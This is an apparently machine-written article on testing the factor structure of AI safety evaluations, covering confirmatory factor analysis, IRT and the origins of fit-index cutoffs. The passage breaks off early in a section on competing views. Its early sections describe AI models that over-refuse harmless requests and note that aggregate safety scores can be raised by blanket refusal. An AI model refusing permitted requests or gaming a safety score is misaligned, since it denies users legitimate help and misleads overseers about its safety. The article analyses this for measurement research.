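# Testing the factor structure of AI safety evaluations: what fit indices and model comparisons can and cannot show

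## What a safety score assumes and how a factor model states it

A safety evaluation of an AI model consists of many scored prompts. Some ask for help with something harmful, to test whether the model refuses, and others check that it still answers harmless questions. Evaluators add up or average the scores, often across several benchmarks (published sets of prompts with a scoring rule), and report the result as a measure of safety or of something narrower, such as refusal of harmful requests. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for mental tests. It checks part of this interpretation by examining whether the responses vary together as they would if the attribute in question influenced them. A fit index is a number that summarizes how closely the responses match that pattern.

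An invented example shows why someone would want such a check. A suite contains 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones that look harmful at first glance, such as a question about killing a computer process. An AI model passes a harmful request by refusing it and a harmless one by answering it. One AI model refuses everything, so it passes all 90 harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, for a total of 90. Another refuses 81 of the harmful requests and answers 9 of the harmless ones, so its total is also 90. The two AI models get the same score, although only the second can mostly tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

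Real benchmarks show the same tension. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 AI models. AI models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer could therefore raise an AI model's aggregate safety score by making it refuse more requests, harmful or harmless.

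Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Cartography*, a study of capability benchmarks, that two AI models can have identical totals and different profiles if the items in a test depend on more than one attribute. The proof takes two items that depend on different attributes and swaps the strengths of the two AI models, so that each model's gain on one item cancels its loss on the other.

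### What adding items up assumes

In psychometrics, a construct is the attribute a score is meant to measure, and an item is a single scored prompt, question or rating. Interpreting a total score as the amount of a construct assumes, first, that all the items measure that construct. If some items depend on willingness to refuse and others on ability to recognise a harmless request, the total mixes the two in proportions that depend on how many items of each kind the designers wrote.

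The items also have to be scored in the same direction, so that a higher score on each one indicates more of the same trait. This is easy to get wrong in safety work, because evaluators usually code each response as 1 if it is the desirable one. Refusing a bomb recipe earns a 1, and so does answering a question about chemistry homework, yet a general readiness to refuse raises the first score and lowers the second. If two subscores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.7, their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6. AI models then differ less on the total than on either subscore, because much of the difference between them cancels out.

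Finally, the score assumes that nothing else makes the item scores rise and fall together. If a program scores refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", AI models that apologise a lot will pass many items, and the items will correlate for a reason that has little to do with harm.

McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that a total also assumes every item counts equally. They took six items from a well-known set of cognitive tests given to 301 people and fitted a factor model in which all six depended equally on the factor and had equal amounts of error. Scores from that model correlated perfectly with the plain sum. When they let the items differ, the sum and the factor scores shared only 76% of their variance, and people with the same sum could get different factor scores. They conclude that summing is itself a strict statistical model.

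That conclusion seems too strong. If one factor underlies the items, a plain sum still tracks it reasonably well when some items are better indicators than others. These differences between items mainly affect how one should estimate the sum's reliability. A substantial second factor is a more serious problem. In the six-item example, three items are verbal and three test speed, so a single factor was doubtful from the start.

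An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by defining a safety index as a weighted sum of unlike outcomes, which psychometricians call a formative variable. Someone drawing up a household budget similarly adds rent to food without assuming that one hidden cause drives both. Correlation among the items matters little in such an index. However, the evaluator must defend the weights, since, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, any combined score contains a choice about how to value refusals against helpful answers. The index also no longer measures how much of some tendency an AI model has, which is how most readers interpret a safety score.

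### The factor model

A factor model turns these assumptions into statements about data. Its observed variables, called indicators, may be single items or scores on whole benchmarks. Each row of the data comes from a respondent, which may be an AI model, one run of an AI model, or a human rater. A factor is an unobserved variable that the analyst estimates from the data and assumes explains why the indicators vary together. A loading is the strength of the relation between a factor and an indicator, and a residual is the part of an indicator that the factors don't explain.

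For one respondent, with every indicator measured from its average, the model is

x = Λη + ε

Here x contains the respondent's scores on the p indicators, η contains its positions on the m factors, and ε contains the residuals. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, with a row for each indicator and a column for each factor. A zero in Λ means that the indicator does not depend on that factor.

Nobody observes η, so the analyst cannot check this equation one respondent at a time. What can be checked is its consequence for the whole group. If the residuals are unrelated to the factors, the variances and covariances of the indicators must be

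Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

The p × p matrix Σ holds the variance of each indicator on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of indicators elsewhere. Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ holds those of the residuals. The superscript T means that the rows and columns of Λ are swapped. A program searches for values of the unknown entries that bring Σ as close as possible to S, the covariance matrix computed from the data. Fit indices are based on the remaining difference between Σ and S.

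Each assumption behind a total score can now be stated as a condition on Λ or Θ. If the items measure a common construct, Λ has a single column. If they are all scored in the same direction, their loadings have the same sign. If they share no other cause, every off-diagonal entry of Θ is zero, a condition called local independence. Local dependence is an association between items that the factors do not account for, and it appears as a nonzero off-diagonal entry of Θ.

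S does not depend on average scores. If every AI model in the sample refused ten more harmful prompts on the same indicator, neither S nor the fit would change. A factor test can therefore provide evidence about what a score measures, but not about whether the AI models are safe. A factor is also not guaranteed to be the construct. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) distinguish the construct, which is the theoretical attribute, from the latent dimension, which is the axis estimated from data to represent it.

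### Six indicators and two factors

For example, an evaluator might have six indicators. The first three are scores on sets of harmful requests, where a higher score means more refusals. The other three are scores on sets of harmless requests, where a higher score means more answers. The evaluator hypothesizes that there are two factors, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which may correlate, and that each indicator loads only on its own factor.

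Six indicators have 6 variances and 15 covariances, which gives the model 21 numbers to reproduce. More respondents make these numbers more precise but do not add to them. The free parameters are the quantities that the program estimates. A factor has no natural unit (doubling its scale and halving its loadings changes nothing), so the analyst sets each factor's variance to 1. That leaves 13 free parameters: 6 loadings, 6 residual variances and 1 correlation between the factors. The model therefore has 21 − 13 = 8 degrees of freedom, the number of independent restrictions that the data could contradict.

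| Factor model | Free parameters | Number free | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated factors | 6 loadings, 6 residual variances, 1 factor correlation | 13 | 8 |
| One factor | 6 loadings, 6 residual variances | 12 | 9 |
| No factors | 6 variances | 6 | 15 |

The model with no factors lets each indicator vary but sets all 15 covariances to zero. Hardly anyone believes it, but some fit indices use it as a baseline. The strict equal-weights model of McNeish and Wolf would have only 2 free parameters here, one loading and one residual variance, each shared by all six indicators. That would leave 19 degrees of freedom.

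The one-factor model is the two-factor model with the correlation between the factors fixed at 1, so the two models are nested and differ by one degree of freedom. If every indicator has a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.8, and the factors correlate at −0.5, then two indicators of the same factor have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two indicators of different factors have a covariance of 0.8 × (−0.5) × 0.8 = −0.32. A one-factor model cannot produce this pattern. To get 0.64 within each group, every loading must be 0.8 or −0.8, which makes every covariance between the groups 0.64 or −0.64. The misfit is therefore all in the nine covariances between the groups.

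If the factors correlate at exactly −1, a single factor of general strictness fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.8 on the refusal indicators and −0.8 on the answering indicators. This one attribute accounts for all the covariances. But the loadings add up to zero, so the plain total of the six indicators contains only residuals and nothing of that attribute. Justifying a total therefore requires checking the signs and sizes of the loadings as well as the fit.

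### Confirmatory analysis and its neighbours

The example uses confirmatory factor analysis (CFA). The analyst decides in advance which indicators belong to which factor, and the program estimates the remaining parameters. The method goes back to Jöreskog's 1969 paper *A General Approach to Confirmatory Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis*, which described how to hold any chosen parameters at fixed values, estimate the others by maximum likelihood, and test the resulting hypothesis with a chi-square statistic.

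Exploratory factor analysis (EFA) uses the same equations but lets every indicator load on every factor. The analyst chooses only the number of factors. Many different loading matrices then imply exactly the same Σ, because turning the factor axes changes the loadings but not the covariances. The analyst therefore has to pick one orientation by a convention known as rotation. With six indicators and two factors, EFA has 4 degrees of freedom and the confirmatory version has 8. The extra 4 come from the zeros in Λ, which state that refusal scores do not depend directly on the answering factor and that answering scores do not depend directly on the refusal factor. These zeros are the evaluator's theory of the test. EFA can still show that one factor is too few, but it does not check whether that theory fits the data.

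Researchers often use principal components analysis in place of EFA. The output looks similar, but a component is a weighted sum of the indicators that captures as much of their variance as possible, including variance unique to a single indicator. The method has no residual term, so it doesn't separate shared variance from error. For this reason, Hardy and colleagues prefer CFA for testing whether a composite is valid, since a CFA model can fail to fit the data, while components describe the main directions of variation. McNeish and Wolf concede that the two approaches often give similar scores in practice. Preacher and MacCallum nonetheless warned that the results can be seriously affected by the popular procedure of running principal components, keeping those with an eigenvalue (the variance a component captures) above 1, and rotating them so that they stay uncorrelated.

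The relation to item response theory (IRT) is closer. IRT models the probability that a respondent passes an item. In the common two-parameter version,

P(pass) = F(a(θ − b))

where θ is the respondent's position on the latent trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises around b. F is an S-shaped curve, either the cumulative normal or the logistic. Most safety items are pass or fail, so this looks like the natural model for them, and the linear equation x = Λη + ε looks wrong, since a score of 0 or 1 cannot be a straight-line function of anything.

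The factor model for binary items solves this by adding a step. Behind each item it supposes a continuous tendency x* = λη + ε, and the respondent passes when x* reaches a threshold τ. Set the variance of x* to 1, so that the residual has variance 1 − λ². A respondent at position η passes when ε is at least τ − λη, which happens with probability F((λη − τ)/√(1 − λ²)). That is the IRT formula again, with

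a = λ/√(1 − λ²) and b = τ/λ.

Takane and de Leeuw (1987), in *On the Relationship between Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, proved the equivalence for the normal curve. Kamata and Bauer (2008), in *A Note on the Relation Between Factor Analytic and Item Response Theory*, checked the conversion on five law-school admission test items from 1,000 examinees, using the logistic curve for both models. The first item had a loading of 0.637, which converts to a discrimination of 0.826, the same value that dedicated IRT software estimated. For the other items, the two methods agreed to within 0.001.

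CFA of binary items and two-parameter IRT are the same model when they have the same factors, pattern of loadings, response curve and trait distribution. They become different models if the analyst treats the zeros and ones as continuous scores or adds a guessing parameter to the IRT model. Even for the same model, the estimates can differ slightly, because factor analysts usually work from correlations between the continuous tendencies assumed to underlie the responses (tetrachoric correlations), and IRT programs from the complete response patterns.

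Despite this equivalence, an IRT study tests structure only if it compares its assumed structure with an alternative. Researchers have widely used IRT to shorten capability benchmarks or find bad items, but Hardy and colleagues observe that such work typically assumes a single dimension.

### Why so few safety benchmarks have had this test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It did not record how many came with a factor analysis, so there is only indirect evidence that most did not. It found that 79% use a pass-fail proportion as the main or only metric, and that only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. The second figure matters for CFA in particular, because a designer who has not decided what the constructs are has no loading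 pattern to test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues believe that their study of eight benchmarks is the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far, and write that the field "has barely scratched the surface" of validation.

Psychologists often neglect to test the structure of their scales too, although the methods have been standard in their field for decades. McNeish and Wolf cite a review in which 40 of 301 studies (13%) offered evidence on the internal structure of their scales. For scales that the researchers had written themselves, 3 of 124 did. Some of the neglect in AI safety probably has the same ordinary cause, which is that people see adding up scores as arithmetic and don't think of it as a claim.

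A lack of item-level data also limits factor analysis of AI evaluations. Computing the covariance between two items requires each respondent's score on both, which published totals do not provide. Totals on several benchmarks allow a factor analysis across benchmarks, but not of the items within each one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, notes that every benchmark run already produces item scores, which evaluators routinely discard after computing the aggregate. It calls for releasing these scores in a standard format by default, and comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

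One of its examples is a task in the bAbI benchmark meant to test simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. A factor analysis of the item responses sorted the items into three clusters that followed the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. AI models evidently differed in which animals they tended to name, and part of the score reflected that tendency instead of deduction. Average accuracy alone would not have shown this.

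The main objection to releasing item-level data is contamination, because developers may train on public items, deliberately or by accident. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers or delay publication, and that open records help outsiders detect contamination. A simpler answer for factor analysis is to release only a table of scores, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. The fit test needs nothing else, so the table can omit the prompts and replies. Researchers need the text later, when they want to know what a factor represents. The other objection is the burden on evaluators. Converting and checking files does take work, but nobody has to run the AI models again.

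Researchers have analysed item scores where they are public. Hardy and colleagues could fit CFA models to data from more than 4,000 AI models because the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available AI models on capability benchmarks, had released nearly 88 million item responses. Stewart and colleagues used the public item scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that averages five safety benchmarks. Four datasets in the suite might measure refusal of harmful requests, but almost every AI model passed almost every item in three of them, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. An item that every model passes has no variance, and so no covariance to analyse, which left only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67.

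Even HarmBench provides a table of only 81 AI models by 398 items. The items have 79,401 variances and covariances, but a covariance matrix computed from 81 respondents can contain at most 80 independent dimensions, whatever the true structure. Ordinary CFA on all the items at once is therefore not feasible. Many of the datasets in OpenEval will be no easier, since the number of AI models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Hardy and colleagues, who had thousands of respondents but also thousands of items, drew random subsets of items and refitted their models many times. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly reduced each benchmark to one score per AI model and then factored the eight scores. This makes the problem small enough to handle, but it assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, which the HarmBench audit by Stewart and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

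## How the fit indices are calculated and where the cutoffs came from

To bring the implied covariance matrix Σ close to the observed matrix S, the program needs a single number for the distance between them. Under maximum likelihood, the standard method for continuous scores, that number is

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

where p is the number of indicators, |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If Σ equals S, the two logarithms cancel, the trace equals p, and F is zero. Any difference between the matrices makes F positive.

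In the simplest case, two standardized indicators correlate at r and the model treats them as uncorrelated. F is then −ln(1 − r²), which is about 0.01 when r is 0.1 and about 0.29 when r is 0.5. F grows roughly with the square of the error, so one large error raises it more than several small ones.

### The chi-square test of exact fit

Multiplying the smallest F that the program can reach by N − 1, where N is the number of respondents, gives the model's chi-square:

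χ² = (N − 1)F

If the model holds exactly in the population, the indicators are normally distributed and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution whose mean equals the degrees of freedom. With 8 degrees of freedom, a correct model's chi-square will therefore typically be about 8 and will exceed 15.5 in only 5% of samples.

Suppose an evaluator has scores for 200 AI models on the six indicators from the earlier example, three for refusing harmful requests and three for answering harmless ones. The chi-square values, which are invented, are 20 on 8 degrees of freedom for the two-factor model, 60 on 9 for the one-factor model, and 600 on 15 for the model with no factors. If the two-factor model were correct, a chi-square of 20 or more would occur in about 1% of samples, so the test rejects that model. It rejects the other two far more decisively.

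Unlike in most significance tests, the analyst here hopes for a nonsignificant result, and the easiest way to get one is to use few respondents. Suppose a model with two indicators leaves out a correlation of 0.1 between them. Chi-square is then about 2 with 200 respondents and about 20 with 2,000. The 5% limit for one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the analyst would accept the model in the smaller study and reject it in the larger one, although the error is the same and probably too small to affect how anyone interprets the score. Anderson and Gerbing noted in 1984 that very large samples can lead to rejection over residuals of no practical importance, and that poor models can pass when samples are very small. The psychologist David Kenny considers the test reasonable for about 75 to 200 cases, but notes that with 400 or more it is almost always significant.

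This matters because hardly any model of real data is free of error, which is why Chen, Curran and colleagues (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Use of Fixed Cutoff Points in RMSEA*, call the requirement of exact fit generally unrealistic. If a model assumes that refusal scores have no direct dependence on the answering factor, the true dependence is almost certainly not exactly zero. With enough respondents the chi-square test will detect this, and the evaluator will have learned little. Jöreskog and Sörbom, who wrote the early factor-analysis program LISREL, had already suggested treating chi-square as a measure of fit instead of a test, partly because real data seldom meet the test's assumptions. Most later indices follow that suggestion and rescale chi-square.

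### RMSEA: misfit per degree of freedom

Steiger and Lind presented the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) in 1980. It estimates how large the misfit is:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

A correct model's chi-square equals its degrees of freedom on average, so the formula subtracts the degrees of freedom to remove the part due to sampling error. The remainder, called the noncentrality, reflects real misfit, and the program sets it to zero if it is negative. The formula then divides by N − 1 to remove the effect of sample size and by the degrees of freedom to correct for complexity. TIBCO's software documentation, *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit*, explains that a more complex model generally fits a given covariance matrix better, so without this correction the index would favour models with many free parameters. Finally, the square root undoes the squaring in the discrepancy.

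For the two-factor model, (20 − 8) / (8 × 199) is 0.0075, and its square root is 0.087. For the one-factor model, the result is 0.169. The index has no upper limit, and a value of zero means that it detects no misfit.

If the evaluator collects 2,000 AI models and the true misfit stays the same, chi-square for the two-factor model rises to about 129, but RMSEA stays near 0.087. With 50 AI models, chi-square would be about 11, and the exact test would usually accept the model. With 4,000, about the size of Hardy and colleagues' sample, a misfit of only 0.02 on the RMSEA scale would produce a chi-square of about 21 on 8 degrees of freedom, and the exact test would reject the model.

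RMSEA also has an approximately known sampling distribution, so a program can compute a confidence interval for it. For the two-factor model the 90% interval runs from about 0.04 to about 0.135, a range that includes both good and unacceptable fit. Chen and colleagues describe two tests based on the interval. The test of close fit rejects a model if the whole interval lies above some value, usually 0.05. The test of not-close fit starts from the hypothesis that the model fits badly, and rejects that hypothesis only if the whole interval lies below the value. With 200 respondents and 8 degrees of freedom, neither test rejects its hypothesis for the two-factor model, so the data are too few to show whether the model fits closely. They are enough to reject close fit for the one-factor model, whose interval begins at about 0.13.

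### CFI: improvement on a model with no correlations

Bentler's comparative fit index (CFI), from 1990, starts from the same excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom, but compares it with the excess for the model with no factors:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline, a model with no factors. A CFI of 0 means the model with factors fits no better than the baseline, and a CFI of 1 means no misfit remains beyond sampling error. In the example, the baseline's excess is 600 − 15 = 585. The two-factor model has an excess of 12, so it removes about 98% of the baseline's misfit. The one-factor model has an excess of 51 and removes about 91%.

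| Factor model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated factors | 20 | 8 | 0.087 | 0.979 |
| One factor | 60 | 9 | 0.169 | 0.913 |
| No factors | 600 | 15 | 0.443 | 0 |

The most common cutoffs today are at least 0.95 for CFI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA. The two-factor model passes one and fails the other. The one-factor model fails both, although it would pass the older and still popular CFI cutoff of 0.90.

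### Why the two indices disagree

RMSEA and CFI both divide the model's χ² − df, but by different quantities. RMSEA divides it by the degrees of freedom and the sample size, so it depends on the misfit per restriction. CFI divides it by the baseline model's misfit, so it depends on how strongly the indicators correlate. If the six indicators correlated more weakly and the baseline's chi-square were 100 instead of 600, the two-factor model's CFI would fall from 0.98 to 0.86, but its RMSEA would still be 0.087. If instead the same excess of 12 came from a larger model with 80 degrees of freedom, RMSEA would fall to about 0.03.

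A little algebra combines the two formulas:

1 − CFI = (df / df₀) × (RMSEA / RMSEA₀)²

Here RMSEA₀ is the RMSEA of the no-factor model, which serves as the baseline. In the example it is 0.443, about five times the two-factor model's value. Because the formula squares this ratio, the two-factor model's misfit is a very small fraction of the baseline's. The CFI cutoff is therefore easy to meet when indicators are strongly correlated. If they are only weakly correlated, the baseline fits less badly and the RMSEA cutoff becomes the easier one to meet.

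Both kinds of disagreement occur in real data. In *Inconsistant fit*, a question on the forum of the Mplus statistics program, Tessier (2008) reported a factor model with 560 observations and only 5 degrees of freedom that had a CFI of 0.991 and an RMSEA of 0.141. Bengt Muthén, who developed Mplus, replied that such discrepancies can occur and suggested comparing the model with competing ones.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports the opposite case, in a test of a questionnaire written for AI models. Its preregistered criteria were an RMSEA below 0.08 and values above 0.90 for both CFI and the related Tucker–Lewis index (TLI). The confirmatory model had an RMSEA of 0.079, just inside the limit, but a CFI of 0.528 and a TLI of 0.518. TLI equals 1 − (RMSEA / RMSEA₀)², where RMSEA₀ is the RMSEA of a model with no correlations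 between items, so RMSEA₀ must have been about 0.11. The items correlated so weakly that even a model with no factors would have come close to an acceptable RMSEA. The passing RMSEA is therefore very weak evidence for the model. CFI is the better guide here, and it shows that about half of the misfit the factors should have explained was still there.

The researchers then let every item load on every factor, which raised CFI only to 0.646. They based their case on how closely the loadings agreed between two halves of the data, and did not claim good fit. This agreement is evidence that the pattern is stable, but not that the factor model reproduces the correlations.

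Lai and Green (2016) studied such conflicts and warn against treating a disagreement as a sign of a particular error in the model or flaw in the data. The two indices measure the same discrepancy in different ways, and their cutoffs are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a model to pass both or fail both. Evaluators should therefore report both, along with the chi-squares and degrees of freedom for the model and the baseline, so that readers can calculate the other indices. If evaluators chose the index after seeing the results, many models would pass on one or the other.

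### SRMR: the size of the residual correlations

The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is calculated directly from the correlations, without chi-square. The analyst subtracts the model-implied correlation matrix from the observed one, squares the differences, averages them over the p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries and takes the square root. The SRMR is the easiest of the indices to interpret because it is on the same scale as the correlations. An SRMR of 0.05 means that the model's correlations typically differ from the observed ones by about 0.05.

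The correlation matrix for three refusal scores and three answering scores has 21 distinct entries, counting the diagonal. If a one-factor model misses each of the nine correlations between refusal and answering scores by 0.1 and gets the rest right, SRMR is √(0.09/21), or about 0.065, which passes the usual cutoff of 0.08. A model that misses a single correlation by 0.3 has the same SRMR. The first pattern of errors suggests a missing factor, while the second suggests that two indicators share something specific, such as nearly identical prompts.

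RMSEA and CFI also each reduce the whole matrix to one number. Hardy and colleagues point out that global indices do not show where a structure fails, so they calculated statistics for individual pairs of items. An evaluator with six indicators can more simply report the residual correlations in a small table.

### Where 0.05 and 0.90 came from

The RMSEA cutoff of 0.05 comes from a 1993 chapter by Browne and Cudeck. They wrote that a value of about 0.05 or less would indicate close fit, that one of about 0.08 or less would indicate a reasonable error of approximation, and that they would not want to use a model with a value above 0.1. They did not derive these values from a proof or a simulation. They warned that the 0.05 figure rests on subjective judgment and "cannot be regarded as infallible or correct", and defended it only as more reasonable than requiring an RMSEA of exactly zero.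 A manual for the statistics program AMOS, available on ManualsOnline, reprints the passage, including the warning.

Chen and colleagues report that applied researchers came to treat 0.05 as a gold standard despite the warning, and that LISREL, AMOS, Mplus and SAS all began to print a test of whether RMSEA is at most 0.05. These programs are widely used, so their default output probably did more to establish the cutoff than any argument for it.

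The choice among Browne and Cudeck's three cutoffs can determine whether a structure is accepted. Hardy and colleagues fitted six structures to capability benchmarks and obtained RMSEAs between 0.04 and 0.09. Four of the six structures pass at a cutoff of 0.05, five pass at 0.08, and all six pass at 0.10, including one in which the abilities behind different benchmarks are unrelated.

The CFI cutoff of 0.90 comes from a remark Bentler and Bonett made in 1980, before CFI existed. They wrote that, in their experience, models with values below 0.9 could usually be improved substantially. They were discussing TLI and their own normed fit index, and they expected further experience to establish what different values meant. Researchers later applied the number to CFI. The remark doesn't justify accepting a model because it scores above 0.9, since such a model might also be open to substantial improvement.

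### Hu and Bentler's simulations

Hu and Bentler wanted a better basis for the cutoffs than experience. In papers from 1998 and 1999, they simulated data from known factor models, fitted both the correct model and deliberately wrong ones, and recorded the resulting index values. In *The Search for “Optimal” Cutoff Properties* (2006), Sivo, Fan and colleagues repeated part of this work and described the models in detail.

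Each model had 15 indicators and three factors. In the simple version, every factor had five indicators of its own, with loadings between 0.70 and 0.80, and the factors correlated at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The wrong models fixed one or two of those correlations at zero. In the complex version, a few indicators also loaded on a second factor at 0.70, and the wrong models left out one or two of these extra loadings. Hu and Bentler used six sample sizes from 150 to 5,000 and seven kinds of distribution, some normal and some not, and drew 200 samples for each combination.

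The 1998 paper found that the indices differed in which errors they detected. SRMR was the most sensitive to wrong factor correlations, while RMSEA, CFI, TLI and several related indices were the most sensitive to missing loadings. The published parameters of the simple model show why. If the factor correlation of 0.50 is fixed at zero, the model implies zero for 25 correlations between indicators whose true values average about 0.28. These residuals are large, and with unlimited data SRMR is between 0.13 and 0.14. But only one of the model's 88 restrictions is false, and RMSEA spreads the misfit over all of them, so it is just under 0.05. CFI is about 0.97 because the 15 indicators correlate strongly within their groups, which makes the baseline model fit very badly. An analyst who looked only at RMSEA and CFI would accept a model that treats two substantially related factors as unrelated.

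For this reason Hu and Bentler recommended reporting two indices together, SRMR and one of the others. The 1999 paper tried many combinations of cutoffs and counted how often each combination rejected correct models and wrong ones. For maximum likelihood, they concluded that good fit requires values close to these:

| Index | Recommended value |
|---|---|
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower |
| RMSEA | 0.06 or lower |
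| CFI and TLI | 0.95 or higher |

They added that RMSEA and TLI reject too many correct models when samples are small. In the replication by Sivo and colleagues, the RMSEA cutoff had to be as lenient as about 0.06 to avoid rejecting any correct models with 150 respondents, whereas 0.02 was enough with 2,500 or more.

These cutoffs balance the risk of rejecting correct models against the risk of accepting wrong ones, but only for one family of factor models with a few errors deliberately built in. Hu and Bentler qualified the cutoffs with "close to", and Chen and colleagues cite a 2004 warning by Marsh, Hau and Wen against treating them as golden rules, because they may not carry over to factor models with milder errors. The cutoffs still improve on personal experience, since anyone can repeat the simulation and see how well a cutoff works under stated conditions. But most safety evaluations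 don't match the simulated conditions. Their items are pass or fail, their samples often contain fewer than 150 AI models, and nobody knows in advance which errors to expect.

### What later papers credit them with

Researchers who study AI models cite the 1999 paper for cutoffs that differ from its own. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in AI models, cites it for an RMSEA cutoff of 0.05 and a cutoff of 0.95 for both CFI and the goodness-of-fit index (GFI). *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which tests whether AI models can simulate survey respondents, cites it for an "acceptable" RMSEA of 0.08 and an "acceptable" CFI of 0.90, with 0.06 and 0.95 as the values for good fit. A factor model with an RMSEA of 0.07 would therefore be acceptable under the cutoff in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* but not under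 the one in *AuAu*.

Hu and Bentler's 1999 paper is the correct source for the CFI cutoff of 0.95. The more lenient cutoffs, 0.08 for RMSEA and 0.90 for CFI, are an older convention, and Hu and Bentler's results were an argument for replacing 0.90 with something stricter. The source of the 0.05 cutoff for RMSEA is less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues summarize the 1999 paper as recommending a test at 0.05 or 0.06, but the paper's stated conclusion is 0.06, and the use of 0.05 to mark close fit comes from Browne and Cudeck. Citing Hu and Bentler's simulation for 0.05 makes it look like an empirical result, but Browne and Cudeck described it as a judgment.

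The 0.95 cutoff for GFI is wrongly credited to Hu and Bentler. They did not include GFI among the indices they recommended in 1998, and their 1999 conclusions give no cutoff for it. They do give 0.95 for gamma hat, which estimates the population value of GFI. That may be why people came to use 0.95 for GFI, but the two indices can differ a great deal in small samples.

### GFI and why many methodologists dropped it

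Jöreskog and Sörbom proposed GFI in 1981. Its purpose is similar to that of R² in regression, and researchers usually describe it as the share of the observed variances and covariances that the model reproduces. Under maximum likelihood the formula is

GFI = 1 − tr[(Σ⁻¹S − I)²] / tr[(Σ⁻¹S)²]

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Σ equals S, then Σ⁻¹S equals I, the fraction is zero and GFI is 1. The appeal is obvious, since the index has a familiar scale and needs no baseline model.

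The trouble is that the formula makes no allowance for sampling error. For most factor models and moderate misfit, GFI is approximately p / (p + 2F). Even a correct model has an F above zero in any finite sample, on average about df / (N − 1). RMSEA and CFI subtract the degrees of freedom to remove this part, but GFI counts it as misfit. A correct model therefore has an expected GFI of roughly

p / (p + 2df / (N − 1))

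If Hu and Bentler's simple model, with 15 indicators and 87 degrees of freedom, is correct, its expected GFI is 0.93 with 150 respondents and above 0.99 with 2,500. Sivo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The highest GFI cutoff that kept every correct model was 0.89 with 150 respondents, 0.96 with 500 and 0.99 with 2,500. Among their correct models, sample size accounted for 96% of the variation in GFI, compared with 23% for CFI and 22% for RMSEA. A fixed GFI cutoff of 0.95 would therefore reject many correct models in a study of 150 respondents only because the sample is small.

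SRMR partly shares this weakness, though its defenders mention it less often. Sample size accounted for 87% of its variation among the correct models. In a sample of 100, the observed correlation between two unrelated indicators typically differs from zero by about 0.1, and the ordinary SRMR includes this sampling error. An evaluator with few AI models should use a corrected version.

The expected GFI of a correct model also falls as indicators are added, because the degrees of freedom grow roughly with the square of the number of indicators. With 200 respondents, a correct two-factor model has an expected GFI of about 0.99 if it has 6 indicators and about 0.88 if it has 30. With 81 respondents, the number of AI models in the HELM Safety data, the expected GFI with 30 indicators is only about 0.75, so an evaluator who applied the 0.95 cutoff would reject the correct structure almost every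 time.

The GFI overstates fit when there are few indicators. The one-factor model in the worked example has a GFI of about 0.91, which passes the conventional cutoff of 0.90, even though its RMSEA is 0.169 and its chi-square is nearly seven times its degrees of freedom.

These objections apply partly to the use of a fixed cutoff rather than to GFI itself. An analyst can instead simulate data from the fitted model, with the same numbers of respondents and indicators, and check whether the observed GFI is unusually low for a correct model of that size. Gamma hat achieves much the same by subtracting the expected sampling error from the discrepancy. But either correction removes GFI's main advantage, which is that it is a simple share anyone can interpret without further calculation.

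## Three views of what a fit test can establish

Researchers disagree about what fit statistics such as chi-square, RMSEA and CFI imply for a safety score, and their positions fall roughly into three groups. On the structural view, a single score should pass a test of its structure before anyone interprets it as a measure of one thing. On the tailored view, factor models are useful, but each needs a test suited to it rather than universal cutoffs. On the causal view, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute causes the responses, and reproducing covariances does not show that. Several researchers combine two of these views.

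### The structural view: a score should earn its interpretation

Hardy and colleagues argue that a leaderboard ranking is already a claim about measurement, namely that one number reflects some underlying capability and that differences in the number reflect differences in the capability. Unlike a leaderboard, a factor model puts this claim in a form that data could contradict.

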